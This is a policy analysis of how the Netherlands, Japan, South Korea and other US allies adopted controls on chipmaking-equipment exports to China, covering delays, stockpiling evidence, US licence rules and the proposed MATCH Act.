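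The allies had just coordinated controls on Russia outside the regimes. Wolf and Weinstein expected this cooperation to fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and budgets. They proposed ten standards for national export control agencies. The most important would give each agency clear power to quickly impose controls on unlisted items, particular end uses, named buyers, single countries and the activities of its country's own citizens. Other standards called for more staff, shared intelligence and coordinated licensing decisions. Wolf and Weinstein also recommended a new regime.

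This account fits South Korea well, because the National Assembly had to change the Foreign Trade Act first. It also fits the EU as an institution, because the Commission could not choose items for Annex I by itself.

The argument fits Japan and the Netherlands less well, because neither needed a new statute. Japan had issued its final ordinance on the 23 items a month before the article appeared, and the Dutch trade minister signed her order that June. A narrower version of the argument holds up better, because the new lists did not give either government an Entity List or power over foreign-made machines.

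### The case that allies could have done more

Allen and Goldston argue that a government needs three things to make export controls work: legal authority, the capacity to administer and enforce the rules, and the will to use both. They rely heavily on the fact that Japan and the Netherlands drew up their lists under existing law. A lack of legal authority therefore cannot fully explain the delay.

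Allen and Goldston apply the same reasoning to services. The allies already have some power to restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston conclude that most of them could follow the United States in counting work for an advanced Chinese chip plant as such help, without changing their laws. They call these allies' refusal to do so "a political choice".

This account is convincing about what governments have tried, but less convincing about what their courts would accept. Most chips from an advanced plant go into civilian products, so a company could reasonably dispute the link to nuclear or chemical weapons. Japan would also have to amend its Foreign Exchange Act to control engineers living abroad. The Dutch and Japanese governments could avoid such arguments by controlling parts and technical knowledge instead of labour.

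Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new legislation. This suggests that officials sometimes describe the law as a barrier when nobody has yet pressed them to test it. Similarly, the Commission adopted a new reading of Article 17 in 2025, although the article itself had not changed.

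Russia is still an imperfect comparison, because the EU acted against it mainly through sanctions, and its members had no comparable agreement on China.

#### Staff and budgets

The United States gave the Bureau of Industry and Security $222.4 million for the 2024 financial year, according to Allen and Goldston. This was almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025. Even the American agency was short of resources. Its licensing workload had roughly doubled since 2012 while its budget for this work had stayed almost flat after inflation, and its staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008.

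A small staff probably did little to delay the Dutch list, because the ministry expected few applications. Staffing matters more for controls on buyers and uses, because officials must investigate shell companies and find out what a plant makes. Small staffs therefore explain the narrowness of allied controls better than their late start.

#### Doubts about the purpose

Wolf later gave much more weight to persuasion. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) said that most people he met at export control conferences abroad did not understand the reasons for the American rules on China. One comment he reported was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." People also asked him what a type of memory chip had to do with a nuclear weapon.

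Many of them assumed that an item should need a licence only if it had a direct connection to a weapon. Wolf would explain that the United States was controlling the machines that make chips for the computers used to design better weapons. Most then said they understood the American motives better. Some had understood all along but did not object, because the controls gave their own countries' companies an advantage. Others thought the policy could never work, since no ally would give up so much of the Chinese market.

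These are Wolf's impressions, mostly from conferences, and he acknowledged that he did not know what governments told one another in private. But he had argued that allied laws were too narrow, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the political obstacle. He told the commission that allies would adopt the new kinds of control only if they believed their own security required it. He also wanted the United States to offer them economic benefits and help them obtain new legal powers.

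The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Wolf wants persuasion as well as new laws, while Allen and Goldston want allies to pass legislation if they need it to control foreign-made goods. They still differ on whether the first obstacle is a lack of legal powers or a lack of political will. For controls on listed machines, the evidence favours Allen and Goldston in Japan and the Netherlands, and Wolf and Weinstein in South Korea. To control sales to named buyers and foreign-made goods, most allies would need new powers, but their legislatures have little reason to grant them as long as ministers do not want to use them.

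### What the allied governments say

The Dutch and Japanese governments describe their controls as licence requirements for sensitive machines, whatever the destination, rather than as an incomplete copy of the American controls. They say they then judge each sale. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they too see their system as applying in principle to all countries.

#### Whether neutral rules are weaker

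Allen and Goldston recommend replacing such rules with controls on China as a whole. Otherwise, they expect shell companies to evade allied controls, as they evaded earlier US limits on sales to the Chinese military.

The Dutch and Japanese lists require a licence to export a listed immersion machine to China, whether the buyer is a shell company in Shanghai or an army laboratory. The weakness is in the next step, when an official has to decide whether the buyer is genuine. The American presumption of denial removes most of that judgement. Dutch or Japanese officials could produce the same result without a rule that mentions China by refusing every application to export a certain machine there, as the Dutch government has in effect done with EUV machines.

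Neutral wording therefore does not make the control narrower, but it leaves governments room to approve some Chinese purchases.

#### Security, trade and retaliation

The Dutch government was examining the security risk well before October 2022. According to Allen and Goldston, an internal defence ministry memo from October 2020 concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. The memo also recorded an "emphatic appeal" from the United States not to export EUV technology to China. The ministry had its own security reasons, but Washington also influenced its view.

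The governments also had to consider large commercial losses. In the first three quarters of 2024, China bought around half of the chipmaking equipment Japan sold. About 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022. That figure overstates China's own demand because it includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Even so, a Chinese restriction could have disrupted the trade.

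Chinese officials made such threats openly. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said that Dutch cooperation with the United States would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this". When Japan proposed more controls in January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Wolf and Weinstein accept that retaliation is a legitimate concern, but argue that countries can reduce the harm by acting together, and cite the support Lithuania received after a dispute with Beijing. But Lithuania's partners did not have to replace a market that bought half of a major industry's output.

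The German government was more receptive to some American requests than to others. In March 2024, American officials asked it to stop the German company Carl Zeiss from shipping optical components for advanced chip production to China, and it was reluctant. Four months later, it added etching machines and other chip technology to its national control list. Officials told Allen and Goldston that they did this to align Germany with the American controls.

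The Dutch government now defends this right to choose more openly. Ministers travelled to Washington twice in quick succession in 2026 to discuss a US bill that would restrict ASML's sales, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). It cited sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far", Quell reported.

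The Dutch and Japanese governments' account explains the narrow scope of their controls better than the timing. Both governments had been considering wider controls since 2020 and 2021, but announced them only after the United States had adopted its own and asked them to follow.

### Where the months went

The dates of the Japanese and Dutch controls show how much of the delay the legal process can explain.

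| Stage | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| From the US rules of 7 October 2022 to the announcement of a national control | 175 days | 152 days |
| From the announcement to the final text | 53 days | 107 days |
| From the final text to the start of the control | 61 days | 70 days |
| Total | 289 days | 329 days |

More than half of Japan's delay and almost half of the Netherlands' came before each government announced its controls. For most of that time, they were negotiating with the United States or deciding how to act on the understanding of January 2023. Drafting, consultation and signature accounted for less than a fifth of the total delay in Japan and about a third in the Netherlands. Both governments also gave companies about two months' notice.

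The notice period was also partly a choice, since the Netherlands' September 2024 extension took effect only a day after publication. If the Netherlands had given the same notice in 2023, its first control would have taken effect around the beginning of July.

Some of the early delay arose because the United States published its own rules almost four months before it reached the understanding with its allies. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of allied will was more to blame. The dates don't show which, because either could have slowed the negotiations.

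Other allies took longer. Germany extended its list about 21 months after the American rules, although it had the power to do so throughout. South Korea listed its first non-regime items after almost 29 months, and the EU after 37. Legal obstacles explain more of the South Korean delay, since 13 months passed between the vote to amend the Foreign Trade Act and the first new list. But the National Assembly did not vote until January 2024, and neither it nor the government had to wait that long.

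### Did Chinese companies stockpile?

China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to almost $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data summarised in China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs*. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls were about to begin. Allen and Goldston treat the increase as evidence that the delay in allied controls let Chinese companies stockpile equipment.

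Shen (2023) reported in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that the coming controls had prompted a rush of orders. China imported $2.58 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, while ASML had projected $2.36 billion. Total Dutch goods exports to China rose by 16 per cent between January and July while Germany's fell by 8 per cent, according to *Imports from China down in 2023, exports up* by the Dutch statistics office, CBS. Machinery and equipment accounted for €898 million of the Dutch increase, though this category includes much more than chipmaking tools.

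The evidence that Chinese companies rushed to buy before the controls is weaker for Japan. China imported $804 million of Japanese chipmaking equipment in June 2023, the last full month before the controls. This was 41.6 per cent more than in May but 10.5 per cent less than in June 2022 (Li 2023). Imports for the first half of the year came to $4.83 billion, or about $805 million a month, so June was an average month after a weak May. Japan had been China's largest foreign supplier since 2015 (South China Morning Post 2023), so a general rush to buy should have shown up in these figures. Chinese companies may have bought more in July, or rushed to buy only the few kinds of machine that were about to need a licence.

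The totals are also hard to compare. China imported about $40 billion of equipment in 2023, up 14 per cent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool imports climb to $40 billion*. That averages $6.7 billion every two months, well above the supposed record of $5 billion. The Financial Times must have counted a narrower range of machines, so its two-month increase of about 70 per cent is weak evidence about the whole market.

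Import values do not show why a company bought a machine. A lithography machine that arrived in July 2023 may have been ordered before anyone had announced a Dutch control. Chinese companies were also building more plants for older kinds of chip, and would have needed equipment for them in any case. Customs totals cannot be used to measure stockpiling because they do not separate machines that were about to need a licence from those that were not, or show when the machines were ordered.

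### Sales after the controls began

After the deadline passed, China's share of sales rose sharply at two of the main allied suppliers and at an American one, according to Mobile World Live (2024). If Chinese companies had only been buying ahead of the deadline, allied sales should have dropped.

| Company | Country | China's share of sales, spring 2023 | Spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 24% | 49% |
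| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 39.3% | 50% |
| Lam Research | United States | 26% | 39% |

Equipment makers faced weak demand elsewhere, but that alone does not explain China's rising share of sales. Tokyo Electron's sales to China grew by 80 per cent, to 277 billion yen. Based on the shares in the table, China accounted for roughly three-quarters of the company's growth over the year.

Strong Chinese demand for unrestricted tools would explain all three increases. Most chipmaking equipment was never on the allied lists, so these sales do not show that the allied controls failed. Nor do they show that gaps in allied law were diverting business from American firms. Lam Research was subject to the full set of American rules, including those on buyers and services, yet China's share of its sales rose by more percentage points than Tokyo Electron's. Buyers may also have continued stockpiling, since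 in early 2024 they had good reason to expect further restrictions. The Netherlands and Japan both tightened their lists that September.

More recent figures suggest the opposite. Japan's shipments of chipmaking equipment to China fell in 2025, although its chip exports there rose by nearly 48 per cent, according to *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (China Economic Review, 2026). ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published by the Chinese state-run Global Times.

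Wider allied controls may have contributed to this, but Chinese competitors were also taking business. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese-made machines made up about 35 per cent of the tools installed in China's chip plants in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Their share of spending was lower, about 23 per cent. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, attributes the growth to American export controls and to a worldwide shortage of equipment, which has sent Chinese buyers to local suppliers.

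China's share of ASML's sales may be falling because orders from elsewhere are growing, even if Chinese customers are buying as much as before. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong, and plants that make AI chips elsewhere were ordering more of the company's most advanced machines.

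## US rules and bills that demand matching controls from allies

In 2024 the United States began to reward allies for adopting controls like its own. Two rules that year exempted certain countries from new American licence requirements, partly because those countries had similar controls or were about to adopt them. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would set allies a deadline for adopting matching controls and put their exports of chipmaking equipment under American control if they missed it.

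### The September 2024 licence exception

On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers and technology for gate-all-around transistors to the American control list. No regime had agreed to list these items. American exporters now needed a licence to send most of them abroad, even to allies.

The same rule created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets an exporter ship an item without applying for a licence if the bureau has found that the destination country has an equivalent control on that item. The bureau keeps the table of qualifying countries and items on its website, so it can add a country without writing a new rule.

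The bureau applies this test item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not etching machines can qualify for the computers alone. A government with a country-neutral list can pass, because the test depends on whether it requires a licence for the same technology.

Japan qualified immediately, and its own controls on very similar items took effect two days after the American rule. South Korea did not qualify. Its amended Foreign Trade Act had been in force for only 16 days, and the government had not yet changed the decree that defined the new power. When the trade ministry first used that power, in February 2025, it listed several items that the American rule also covered, probably in part to qualify for the exception.

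The pressure on allies was mild, because a country outside the exception lost only licence-free access to a few American technologies. Its companies could still sell whatever its own law allowed.

### The December 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment

The next rule did restrict allied companies' sales. On 2 December 2024 the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to certain advanced chipmaking machines going anywhere in China, and to a wider range of chipmaking machines going to selected Chinese companies on the Entity List. The bureau added 140 names to that list the same day.

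A foreign machine could fall under the rule if it contained a single chip made with American technology or equipment. Almost every chip is, and almost every chipmaking machine contains chips. In principle, the bureau could therefore control nearly all chipmaking equipment, wherever it was built.

In practice, the rule exempted machines exported from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. Companies exporting from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel needed a US licence for the same sales.

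#### Why Japan and the Netherlands were exempt and South Korea was not

Japan and the Netherlands had controlled chipmaking equipment outside the regimes since 2023, but their lists did not yet match the American one. New Dutch controls followed six weeks later, as The Asia Group had predicted, so the bureau was probably rewarding both the controls already in force and those it had been told to expect.

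The test was loose for other countries too. Belgium was exempt, although it later reported having no national controls under Article 9 of the EU regulation. The United States therefore cannot have decided all 33 cases by strictly comparing control lists.

South Korea's control list had no chipmaking equipment beyond what the regimes had agreed. Its ministry published the draft of its first non-regime items four days after the American rule. The missing entries are one reason for South Korea's exclusion, but they do not explain why Belgium was treated better. South Korea has many companies that sell equipment to Chinese chip plants, while Belgium has few, so the bureau may have weighed what each country could supply to China as well as what it controlled.

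#### High-bandwidth memory

The December rule also added high-bandwidth memory to the American list. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, calculated by dividing the memory's speed in gigabytes per second by its area in square millimetres. A 100-square-millimetre stack that transfers 400 gigabytes per second has a density of 4, so it needs a licence.

The bureau applied this control to foreign-made memory through the version of the foreign direct product rule it already used for AI chips. The exemption for 33 countries did not apply to this control. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore needed American permission to sell the memory to China, and an equivalent South Korean control would not have changed that. This may be one reason the ministry's July 2026 proposal apparently left out high-bandwidth memory.

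### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. A draft dated 27 March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out the demands on allies most fully. The demands apply to any "allied supplier country", meaning one that makes the covered equipment and is not a country of concern. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others under an American arms embargo.

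The draft counts components as equipment, so Germany would probably be a supplier country because of Carl Zeiss's optics, even if no German company made a complete lithography machine.

#### Country-wide bans on key equipment

American officials would first draw up a list of equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Whatever they found, the list would have to include:

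- all immersion DUV lithography machines
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked chips
- cryogenic etching equipment, which etches at very low temperatures
- cobalt deposition equipment
- everything that already needed an American licence for any destination in a country of concern

The draft would cover the first four "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That would end ASML's licence-free sales to China of less accurate immersion machines, which the Dutch order still allows because it controls only machines with an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less.

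Allies would have to require a licence for all the listed equipment and apply a policy of denial to every buyer in a country of concern. The one exception is for existing plants owned and operated by companies from outside those countries. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants in China should qualify, but a new plant would not. Both companies would still need the yearly American approvals they already depend on.

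#### Named firms and their plants

Allies would also have to stop sales of almost any item to certain plants, whether or not the item was on a list. The draft's opening statement names 15 Chinese companies. Five make chips or are closely tied to chip production: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The other ten make or supply chipmaking equipment, including NAURA, AMEC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which is developing lithography machines. The Senate bill names only the first five.

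The opening statement has no legal force, but the binding definitions cover more than the 15 names it lists. They cover every toolmaker with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country of concern, as well as subsidiaries, joint ventures and partners in joint research. Read literally, this part of the definition does not require a plant to be in China, so it could cover a European company's own factory if the company developed a tool with a Chinese toolmaker.

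For these plants, the draft uses "applicable item" to mean anything that is or could be made subject to American export rules. This includes foreign products that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumed to depend on American technology, much as in the December 2024 rule. An ordinary industrial pump with an electronic controller could qualify.

#### Servicing and components

The definition of servicing is just as broad. It covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote, as well as sharing good maintenance practices. An ASML engineer who advised a covered plant about its machine by video call would be servicing it. Allies would have to refuse permission for all such help at covered plants.

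The rules on components would stop Chinese plants from repairing their foreign machines and Chinese toolmakers from buying foreign parts to build competing machines. Washington could also use components to enforce the bill against an unwilling ally. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines, and an American rule could forbid their use in any machine bound for China.

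### The 150 days and what follows

The draft sets this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. American officials open talks with the allies immediately and ask them to adopt the controls.
2. By day 60 they give Congress a list of the equipment and plants to be covered.
3. By day 90 they brief Congress on the talks, including any incentives that might persuade allies to agree.
4. By day 150 they either certify that all supplier countries have adopted the controls or name those that have not. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps under its own law.
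5. If they cannot certify every country, they issue regulations that apply American controls to exports from the countries they have named.

The controls in the last step would cover the listed equipment, sales of any applicable item to the covered plants, and servicing there. Officials could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine directly, restrict what its maker does with American components, or both. ASML would then need more than a Dutch licence to ship a machine to China. This was already true for two of its models before the Netherlands listed them in September 2024.

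If an ally adopted matching controls later, officials could lift the American controls on its exports. Officials would have to restore those controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

Although the draft calls for "countrywide controls", it also allows "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". An ally would therefore not have to name China in its law if it refused the sales. The draft is still much more demanding than the licence exception of September 2024, which required a country only to control the same item. A government that required a licence for a machine and then approved one sale in five would not meet the draft's standard.

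### How Congress softened the text

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican representative from Washington State, offered a revised version when the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill in April. The committee approved it 36 to 8. In June he proposed a milder text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | House draft, March 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
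|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Choice of equipment | Fixed minimum, including all immersion DUV machines | Officials choose after a review, in consultation with allies |
| Sales of key equipment to countries of concern | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key plants | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
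| Chinese firms in the opening statement | 15 | None |

The amendment would direct officials to assess specific components, including optics, lasers, DUV light sources and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. It would also let them report to Congress confidentially on allied compliance. This could help the Dutch government, which does not discuss individual licences in public and might not want to admit that it was refusing all of them.

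The amendment was no less strict in other respects. It listed removing allied suppliers' existing exemptions as one way to act against a country that had not complied, so Japan and the Netherlands could lose the exemption they had received in December 2024. American officials would also write to the heads of equipment companies in allied countries to explain the new controls and the penalties for violating them.

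The version in the final defence bill is also softer than the original. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban. It also reported that allies would have 150 days to comply, so the longer deadline in the June amendment may not have survived the negotiations.

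### Whether allied law could meet the demands

The table applies the March draft's demands to the three allies' laws. Its entries are inferences from those laws, not official assessments.

| Demand | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require licences for all immersion DUV machines | Ministerial order | Ministerial ordinance | Ministry notice, if many regime members support the control |
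| Refuse all sales of listed equipment to Chinese-owned plants | Possible through licensing, but at odds with case-by-case policy | Possible through licensing, but at odds with case-by-case policy | Possible through licensing |
| Stop sales of almost any item to named firms | EU sanctions or a change in EU law | New legislation, except where a firm has links to weapons | New legislation |
| Stop all servicing at covered plants | Order for parts, software and technology; new legislation for labour, probably at EU level | Ordinance for technology; new legislation for engineers abroad | Notice for listed technology; new legislation for other help |
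| Control components | Order for specially designed parts | Ordinance for specified parts | Notice, on the same condition as for machines |

#### Listing the machines

The Dutch trade minister could probably meet the demand on immersion machines by removing the overlay limit of 2.40 nanometres from the existing order, which would not require a vote in parliament. EU law allows such an order if it serves public security, but the minister would have to explain how controlling machines too inaccurate for the most advanced chips does so. The public-security argument of 2023 becomes harder to defend as the machines get older.

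METI could do the same through its ordinance but would face a similar difficulty. It would have to show that the control served international peace and security, and a Japanese company could object that the constitution protects its freedom to export.

The South Korean ministry depends on other governments because its decree requires many regime members to support a control. The ministry's July 2026 proposal already includes cobalt deposition and an entry that presumably covers immersion machines, but none of the additions that BKL describes is an etching tool. If too few regime members supported a control on cryogenic etching, the government would have to change the decree, and perhaps the Act, or require a "situational" licence, as it did for Russia. To require that licence, it would have to name China and argue that the tools had a high potential for use in weapons.

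#### Refusing every sale

Once a machine is on a national list, the government needs no new legal power to refuse a licence. The Dutch government could treat DUV machines as it already treats EUV machines. This might be enough, because controls with the same practical effect would satisfy the American draft.

The main obstacle to an announced policy of refusing every Chinese buyer is that it would contradict the Dutch and Japanese governments' assurances that their controls are country-neutral and not an export ban. A Dutch policy of this kind would not necessarily conflict with EU law, since Article 3 of the regulation allows controls that apply only to certain destinations. But the regulation lists factors that an authority must consider for each licence, so a company refused automatically could argue in court that nobody had considered its case.

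Quiet refusals would avoid the announcement but not the lawsuit. They would also be hard to keep secret if ASML had to explain to its investors why its sales to China had stopped.

#### Stopping sales to named firms

Allied law is least suited to meeting this demand. The Dutch government has no equivalent of the Entity List. Article 9 of the EU regulation covers dual-use items, but many products the draft would keep from a covered plant, such as office equipment with a chip inside, would be hard to describe as dual-use. The Dutch parliament could not fill the gap on its own, because the *Werner* judgment allows national export restrictions only where EU law has authorised them. The remaining options are EU sanctions, which need the consent of every member state, or an amendment to the regulation.

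METI could add Chinese chipmakers to its list of foreign organisations if it had evidence of links to weapons, but a listing would not stop sales clearly meant for other uses. Japan would have to amend the Foreign Exchange Act to ban nearly all sales to a company because it makes advanced chips. South Korea can restrict named parties only if they are under UN sanctions, so its National Assembly would also have to change the law.

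#### Servicing and components

All three governments could achieve a lot by controlling what engineers bring or send, as the Dutch orders already do. If the Netherlands listed the remaining immersion machines, ASML could do little work on them in China without a licence.

The draft would also cover the labour itself, and items too ordinary for the orders to control. EU member states may extend the EU rules on technical assistance to unlisted items, but only for uses such as weapons. A general ban on helping advanced chip plants would probably need a change at EU level. Japan would have to amend Article 25 of its act before it could control engineers who live abroad. South Korea already controls some transfers of listed technology by its nationals abroad, but not every kind of repair or advice. The June amendment, which called for licensing but did not require licences to be refused, would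 have been much easier for all three to meet.

The main problem with controlling components is describing them. A list can cover an optical system designed for a lithography machine, but not every lens, cable or power supply that a Chinese toolmaker might find useful. Other governments would also be involved. If an optical component leaves the EU from Germany, the German authorities decide on the licence, unless the owner has already moved it to the Netherlands as part of a machine.

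#### Meeting the deadline

The allies' record suggests that changes to a list could fit within 150 days, while new laws could not.

| Earlier change | Days |
|---|---|
| Japan: from announcing the 23 items to enforcing them, 2023 | 114 |
| EU: from the member states' commitments to the new Annex I, 2025 | 176 |
| Netherlands: from announcing the first control to enforcing it, 2023 | 177 |
| South Korea: from the vote on the Foreign Trade Act to the first new list, 2024–25 | 400 |

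The Netherlands could move faster now that it has a form of order it can use again, and South Korea could skip most of its 400 days if the new items met the conditions in its decree. But the Netherlands could not get the EU regulation amended within 150 days, or even within the maximum of 300 that the June amendment would have allowed. The last full revision took almost five years. Unless the final text requires less than the March draft, the Dutch government would miss the deadline for controls on named firms even if it wanted to comply.

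### The sponsors' case

According to the March draft's opening statement, controls on chipmaking equipment are among America's most effective defences of its lead in chips, but adversaries are exploiting gaps in them. Allied rules should match American ones, according to the statement, to prevent evasion and put companies on equal terms. Baumgartner told reporters that the act would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" out of China.

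The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar case in August, when they urged House leaders to put the chip measures in the final defence bill. In a letter first reported by Semafor, they argued that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting the gaps and called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the tools they needed to challenge American dominance. Support in Congress is bipartisan. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backs the MATCH Act and two related chip bills, Faisal reported.

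Dutch and Japanese companies can freely sell some machines to Chinese firms, while American companies need a licence to make the same sales. It is unclear whether the Dutch and Japanese sales have led to many advanced chips, since Chinese companies have also been building plants for older kinds. But officials may struggle to tell those plants from ones that make advanced chips, because multiple patterning lets a plant make more advanced chips with an older immersion machine.

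The argument about equal terms is strongest for equipment that American, Dutch and Japanese companies all make. It is weaker for immersion lithography, because the bill would reduce ASML's and Nikon's sales but there is no American competitor to protect.

### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands must decide for itself which products Dutch companies export to China, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and trade minister Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to have the proposal dropped. Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

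The government opposes the bill but not all cooperation with Washington on chips, and it has joined the American-led Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains. Its position is also partly commercial, since a ban on all immersion machines would fall largely on ASML. IO+ noted that Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too.

Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. Where the bill would require a change in EU law, the Dutch government also lacks the legal power to comply on its own, and penalising ASML would not give it that power.

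Consultation has a mixed record, however. It produced the Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023, but only after the United States had acted first and pressed both governments for months. The sponsors can fairly argue that allies moved when Washington pushed them. But both governments wrote the lists under their own laws and could defend them as their own decisions, which would be harder with a list drawn up in Washington and a deadline set by Congress.

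### Where the bill stands

Congress attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its first version of the bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). In August the White House still opposed the chip measures, Semafor reported, and a year earlier it had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

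Support grew in early December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of AI chips to China. Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills. One of those two would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require companies to track advanced chips after export.

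For a few days, the MATCH Act's place in the defence bill was uncertain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and Congress might have to postpone it until 2027, IO+ reported on 8 December. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the final text of the bill, which was more than 4,000 pages long and included the MATCH Act. The House could vote within the week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures in the coming days.

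As of that date neither house had held its final vote. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act. If it became law on 31 December with a 150-day deadline, allies would have until 30 May 2027 to comply.
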